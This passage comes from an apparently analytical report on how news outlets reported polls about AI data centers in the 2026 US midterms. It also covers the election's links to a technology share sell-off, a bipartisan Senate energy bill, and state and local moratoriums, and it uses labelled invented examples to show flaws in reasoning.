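This design would miss any effect that was the same everywhere. A voter 200 miles from the nearest site may have turned against Republicans after seeing Trump praise data centers on television. If voters near the sites reacted the same way, comparing near and far precincts would not show the shift.

Survey experiments could measure the effect nationally. Researchers would show people pairs of invented candidates whose party, record and positions on prices, immigration and data centers vary at random, and ask which one they would vote for. The results would show how much a candidate's position on data centers affects people's choices compared with positions on the other issues, and whether voters give any credit to a candidate who, like Abbott, changed position late. The method would probably overstate the issue's effect, because choosing between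 invented candidates is easier than abandoning one's own party in a real election.

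## How were the findings reported, and what followed?

Most outlets reported the exit poll's numbers accurately. The mistakes were usually in the headlines or the sentences around the numbers, which described opposition to a local data center as hatred of all data centers, a rejection of AI or the reason Democrats won. Politicians and investors reacted to the election within days, but the main bill in Congress and part of the fall in technology shares came before voting began.

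### "A top issue"

Reason ran Britschgi's 4 November article under a subheading saying that a majority of voters had told exit pollsters data centers were "a top issue" for them. In the article itself, Britschgi correctly described the result as the share of voters who called data centers a crucial or major factor. Voters could rate several issues that highly, and at least four others ranked above data centers.

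Britschgi reported that the side favoring restrictions lost two of the 41 local measures, while Ballotpedia later counted one loss. Britschgi's article came out the afternoon after the election, so it probably relied on an early count.

The outlets also described the exit poll question differently. NBC gave the factor as "AI and data centers", while AP and CBS wrote "AI data centers". If NBC's wording is correct, the 56 percent includes people who were worried about losing a job to AI and weren't thinking about data centers.

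CBS News reported the result well on 6 November, writing that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters but "not the most crucial issue". But on the same day, CBS News' *AI data center backlash fuels votes for change* stated as fact that concern about AI and data centers "helped drive votes". Rasmussen Reports went further on 23 November, writing that opposition had a "huge impact" on the midterms, though its headline figure, 57 percent opposed to a local data center, doesn't measure impact.

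*Newsweek* published both readings. Mills wrote under the headline "AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown", which rightly separates what people wanted from what decided their votes. But Mills also used Cygnal's 1 percent result, which was for AI, to suggest that data centers weren't much of a priority either.

Other *Newsweek* articles made data centers look decisive. Mollman (2026) wrote in *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* that members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose than those who opposed them. Edwards (2026) wrote in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* that the strongest supporters were the most likely to lose. Both relied on the magazine's scorecard, in which Republicans on average leaned toward supporting data centers and Democrats toward skepticism, so a bad year for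 Republicans would produce this pattern by itself.

Suppose 200 members of each party run again, and 80 percent of the Republicans but 20 percent of the Democrats support data centers. One Republican in ten loses, whatever his or her position, and no Democrat does:

| Invented example | Supporters of data centers | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 160, of whom 16 lose | 40, of whom 4 lose |
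| Democrats | 40, none lose | 160, none lose |
| Share who lose | 8% | 2% |

In this example, supporters lose four times as often even though no voter cared about data centers. *Newsweek* would have to compare Republicans with other Republicans to learn anything about the issue's effect.

Euronews published one story by Pascale Davies in several languages within two minutes, but the headlines made different claims. The English headline, *US midterm elections shows backlash to AI data centres* (2026), mentioned only a backlash. The French one, *États-Unis : les midterms sanctionnent les data centers de l’IA*, said the midterms punished AI data centers. The German one, which begins *US-Zwischenwahlen*, attributed the Democrats' victory to a campaign against the data centers.

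### Local data centers and AI

Mansoor correctly reported in The Intercept on 5 November that about three-quarters of voters opposed data centers in their communities. The headline, "People Hate Data Centers", went well beyond the exit poll, since Stockton's New Jersey poll found much less opposition to data centers across the country than to one in the voter's own town. Mansoor also wrote that communities had "voted directly on their AI concerns", but the measures were about buildings, land and power, and none would have changed what companies can do with AI.

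Two smaller points in the article are also doubtful. Mansoor calls the exit poll consistent with an August survey by Heatmap, a climate news site, in which a similar share would "strongly oppose" a data center nearby. But the exit poll's 76 percent includes people who were only mildly opposed. In Gallup's and Annenberg's surveys, fewer than half were strongly opposed, so either Heatmap's result was very unusual or the word "strongly" is a mistake. Shobita Parthasarathy, a public policy professor, told Mansoor that many Americans were judging data centers by their experience of living near one. But Politico's January poll found more support among people who lived near one, though opinion had changed a lot by November.

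*The Week* collected several other verdicts. Matteo Wong of *The Atlantic* wrote that Americans had "repudiated the AI boom" and cited opposition to local construction, again treating opposition to data centers as opposition to AI. *The Washington Post* disagreed, arguing that voters were "demanding better terms" and pointing to measures that sought financial guarantees or temporary moratoriums instead of permanent bans. That describes the ballot poorly, since only one of Lundry's 47 measures asked for a financial guarantee, and bans outnumbered moratoriums by 18 to 7. The *Post* could have made a better case from the polls, in which support for moratoriums weakened if companies agreed to pay the electricity costs.

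In its summary of a *New York Times* article, The Week also wrote that 40 initiatives to limit or ban data centers had passed, the same mistake Talking Points Memo made.

Writers on the left and right disagreed about whom voters were rejecting. Mansoor described a revolt against tech oligarchs. Kyrylenko (2026) described a rebuke of Trump's agenda in *Voters Revolt Against AI Data Centers, Rebuking Trump's Technocratic Agenda*, written for the right-wing magazine *The New American*. The exit poll partly supports Kyrylenko's view, since most Republicans opposed a local data center while Trump was promoting them. But Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their party's House candidates, so for most of them it wasn't much of a rebuke.

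### One survey and a missing number

Lundry distinguished between local opposition, views of AI and influence on votes more carefully than most, and disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the TrueDot survey. But Lundry mistakenly counted the NBC, CBS and AP results as separate surveys. Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, credited the 76 percent to NBC, while CBS credited it to "CBS News exit polls", so anyone who read both articles would reasonably think that two pollsters had found the same result.

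CNN's early results included the 43 percent who trusted neither party to handle AI, but Britschgi and Mills left that figure out. The omission matters more in Britschgi's article, which concludes that voters who disliked data centers had punished Trump and his party. Many of those voters may have trusted the Democrats no more than the Republicans on AI. Edwards-Levy's later analysis for CNN was more restrained and described the Democrats' supporters as united against Trump.

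### The share sell-off of 5 November

Two days after the election, the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent, and the broader S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent. According to Mollman, these were the worst one-day losses since April 2025, and seven of the largest technology companies together lost about $1 trillion in value.

President Trump said the market had crashed "because the Dumocrats had a big Tuesday". Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, also linked the fall to voters' rejection of data centers. CBS ran the same story nationally as *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* and at its Chicago station as *Dow sheds more than 1,800 points as midterm results spur investor exodus*, a much stronger claim about the cause.

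Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) gave the fullest explanation. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow construction and doubted that the huge spending on AI would pay off. Interest rates had risen since late summer, which made borrowing harder for the smaller companies that rent out AI computing power. Some share prices had also risen so far that a fall was no great surprise.

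The order of events supports this account. On 30 October, before the vote, the Nasdaq fell more than 3.5 percent amid worries about the cost of AI, according to Slashdot's *US Tech Stocks See Sharp Falls As AI Spending Nears $1 Trillion* (2026). CoreWeave, one of the smaller computing companies, dropped 12 percent on 5 November, and by then its shares had lost at least half their value since early October. By the previous evening they must already have lost at least

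$$1-\frac{0.50}{0.88}\approx 0.43$$

or 43 percent, and only one day of that decline came after the election.

The election still probably explains much of the fall on 5 November. Shares in chipmakers and smaller data center companies, which have the most to lose if construction slows, fell furthest. The chipmakers Micron and AMD each dropped about 17 percent, and the data center operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each lost more than 14 percent, while Amazon fell 2.5 percent and Alphabet 2 percent. (Applied Digital owns the project in Harwood, the only town where the side favoring restrictions lost.) This pattern fits the election explanation, but the same companies would probably also have fallen furthest if investors were worried about credit or doubted that AI spending would pay off.

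UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put at risk about 30 percent of the data center capacity expected in 2028. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. Wells Fargo put Texas alone at 27 percent, according to Mollman. If Goldman and Wells Fargo counted in the same way and Goldman included Texas, Texas makes up 60 percent of Goldman's total (27 / 45). Investors' fears therefore depended heavily on Texas, where Governor Abbott had already told the environmental regulator on 21 September to halt data center permits.

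The Nasdaq rose 1.09 percent on 6 November, recovering about a fifth of the previous day's loss. Dan Ives, a partner at an investment firm, told *Newsweek* that investors had treated the Democratic win as the end of AI construction, which he said it would not be. CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* reported that analysts expected the new Democratic governors to slow construction. CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* reported economists' warnings that the backlash could cut off an important source of investment.

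### The industry and the White House

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, told *Newsweek* on 6 November that it would keep working with residents and local leaders "to understand community priorities". It mentioned jobs, tax revenue and affordability, but the remarks *Newsweek* published included no new promise to pay for power. The industry's best-known promise of that kind, the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, dates from March. Euronews reported that Elon Musk responded to the Democrats' victory by saying data centers in space looked rather tempting.

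On the day of the sell-off, Reuters, citing Bloomberg News, reported that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects by outside developers. The change could easily be a response to financing problems, and Reuters did not connect it to the vote.

Trump continued to support AI after the election. On 6 November he wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his term for AI, and that only foolish leaders would refuse the riches it brings. He had softened his message before the vote. In August he warned that places rejecting data centers could end up "backwards and poor", but in October he suggested that companies pay communities or residents a "dividend". The White House also postponed a 6 November meeting of its science and technology advisers, who include the heads of Nvidia and Meta, though the timing alone doesn't show that the election was the reason.

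### Congress

Some Democrats cited the election directly. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt against data centers "one of the top issues of the 2026 election". That claim has the same weakness as *Reason*'s subheading. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". But Andrew Mamo, the Democratic adviser, warned in the *Newsweek* webinar against treating some local opposition as a national mandate, because parts of the country want the economic development.

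The most important vote came on 19 November, when the Senate passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 to 33. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, including their leader, Chuck Schumer. If those 15 had voted no, the bill would have failed by 47 to 48. It still needed the House's approval.

*What BAAJA bill means for data centers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the bill would direct federal regulators to make large data centers pay for their electricity and for the grid upgrades they need. Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democratic sponsor, cites an estimate that data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission costs over ten years under the bill, $35 billion more than under current policy. If all of the extra $35 billion went to lowering household bills, each of the country's roughly 130 million households would save about $27 a year.

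The bill would also speed up reviews for power plants and transmission lines, according to MPR News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an AP article. Bartlett (2026), in *Senate passes bipartisan energy bill amid environmental concerns*, writes that it would speed up approval of data centers too. This makes the bill an odd match for public opinion. Most voters in the Rainey survey wanted a binding law on data centers' power costs, but far fewer wanted to make building easier if local power demand would rise.

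In *This Is Chuck Schumer's Flimsy Excuse for Supporting Data Center Bill*, a partisan newsletter article, Jones (2026) calls Schumer's support for the bill a betrayal of people who "voted against data centers all around the country", though only a few dozen places voted on them. Jones's better argument comes from an analysis by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, which found that the bill would not protect households from higher wholesale power prices.

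In an invented example, households use 100 units of power at $40 each, or $4,000 in total. A new data center needs 10 units, and the extra demand raises the market price to $44. The data center pays $440 for its own power and also pays for its grid connection, as the bill requires. But the households now pay $4,400, $400 more than before, because the higher price applies to everyone.

Two Democrats and two Republicans had introduced the bill in September, so it was not a product of the election. The same month, a Democratic senator blocked a Republican-backed House bill on data centers' energy costs and proposed an alternative, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*. Democrats then blocked the House bill again because they thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy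 costs*. The election may have made some senators keener to act on electricity costs, and Schumer defended the bipartisan bill as a response to the cost of living. But the senators who voted on 19 November belonged to the old Congress, and the new one would not meet until January.

### States and towns

Texas Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had promised to stop approving new data centers until state law protected landowners, air quality, and supplies of water and power. According to Stanciuc, lawmakers have until the middle of 2027 to act in their next session, so the moratorium could end within months, or last much longer if they can't agree. Since Abbott had already halted permits, the moratorium would at first continue an existing policy. It also might not affect projects under construction, such as Nexus Hubbard, a 6,400-megawatt site intended mostly for the AI company Anthropic.

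The Democratic governors-elect of Ohio and Georgia had also promised moratoriums, according to Mansoor. None of the three would take office before January. They had made these promises before the election, so the results didn't prompt the plans, though winning gave the candidates the power to carry them out.

By 12 November *Newsweek* was reporting that more cities were moving to ban data centers "After Midterm Backlash". Some towns were already considering bans before the election, including Dover-Foxcroft, Maine, in September, so the backlash in the headline may not have caused these moves. Local officials did get a clear signal on election day from Piqua, Ohio, a city of 20,000 where Meta plans a $1 billion data center. Voters there removed the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported the project.
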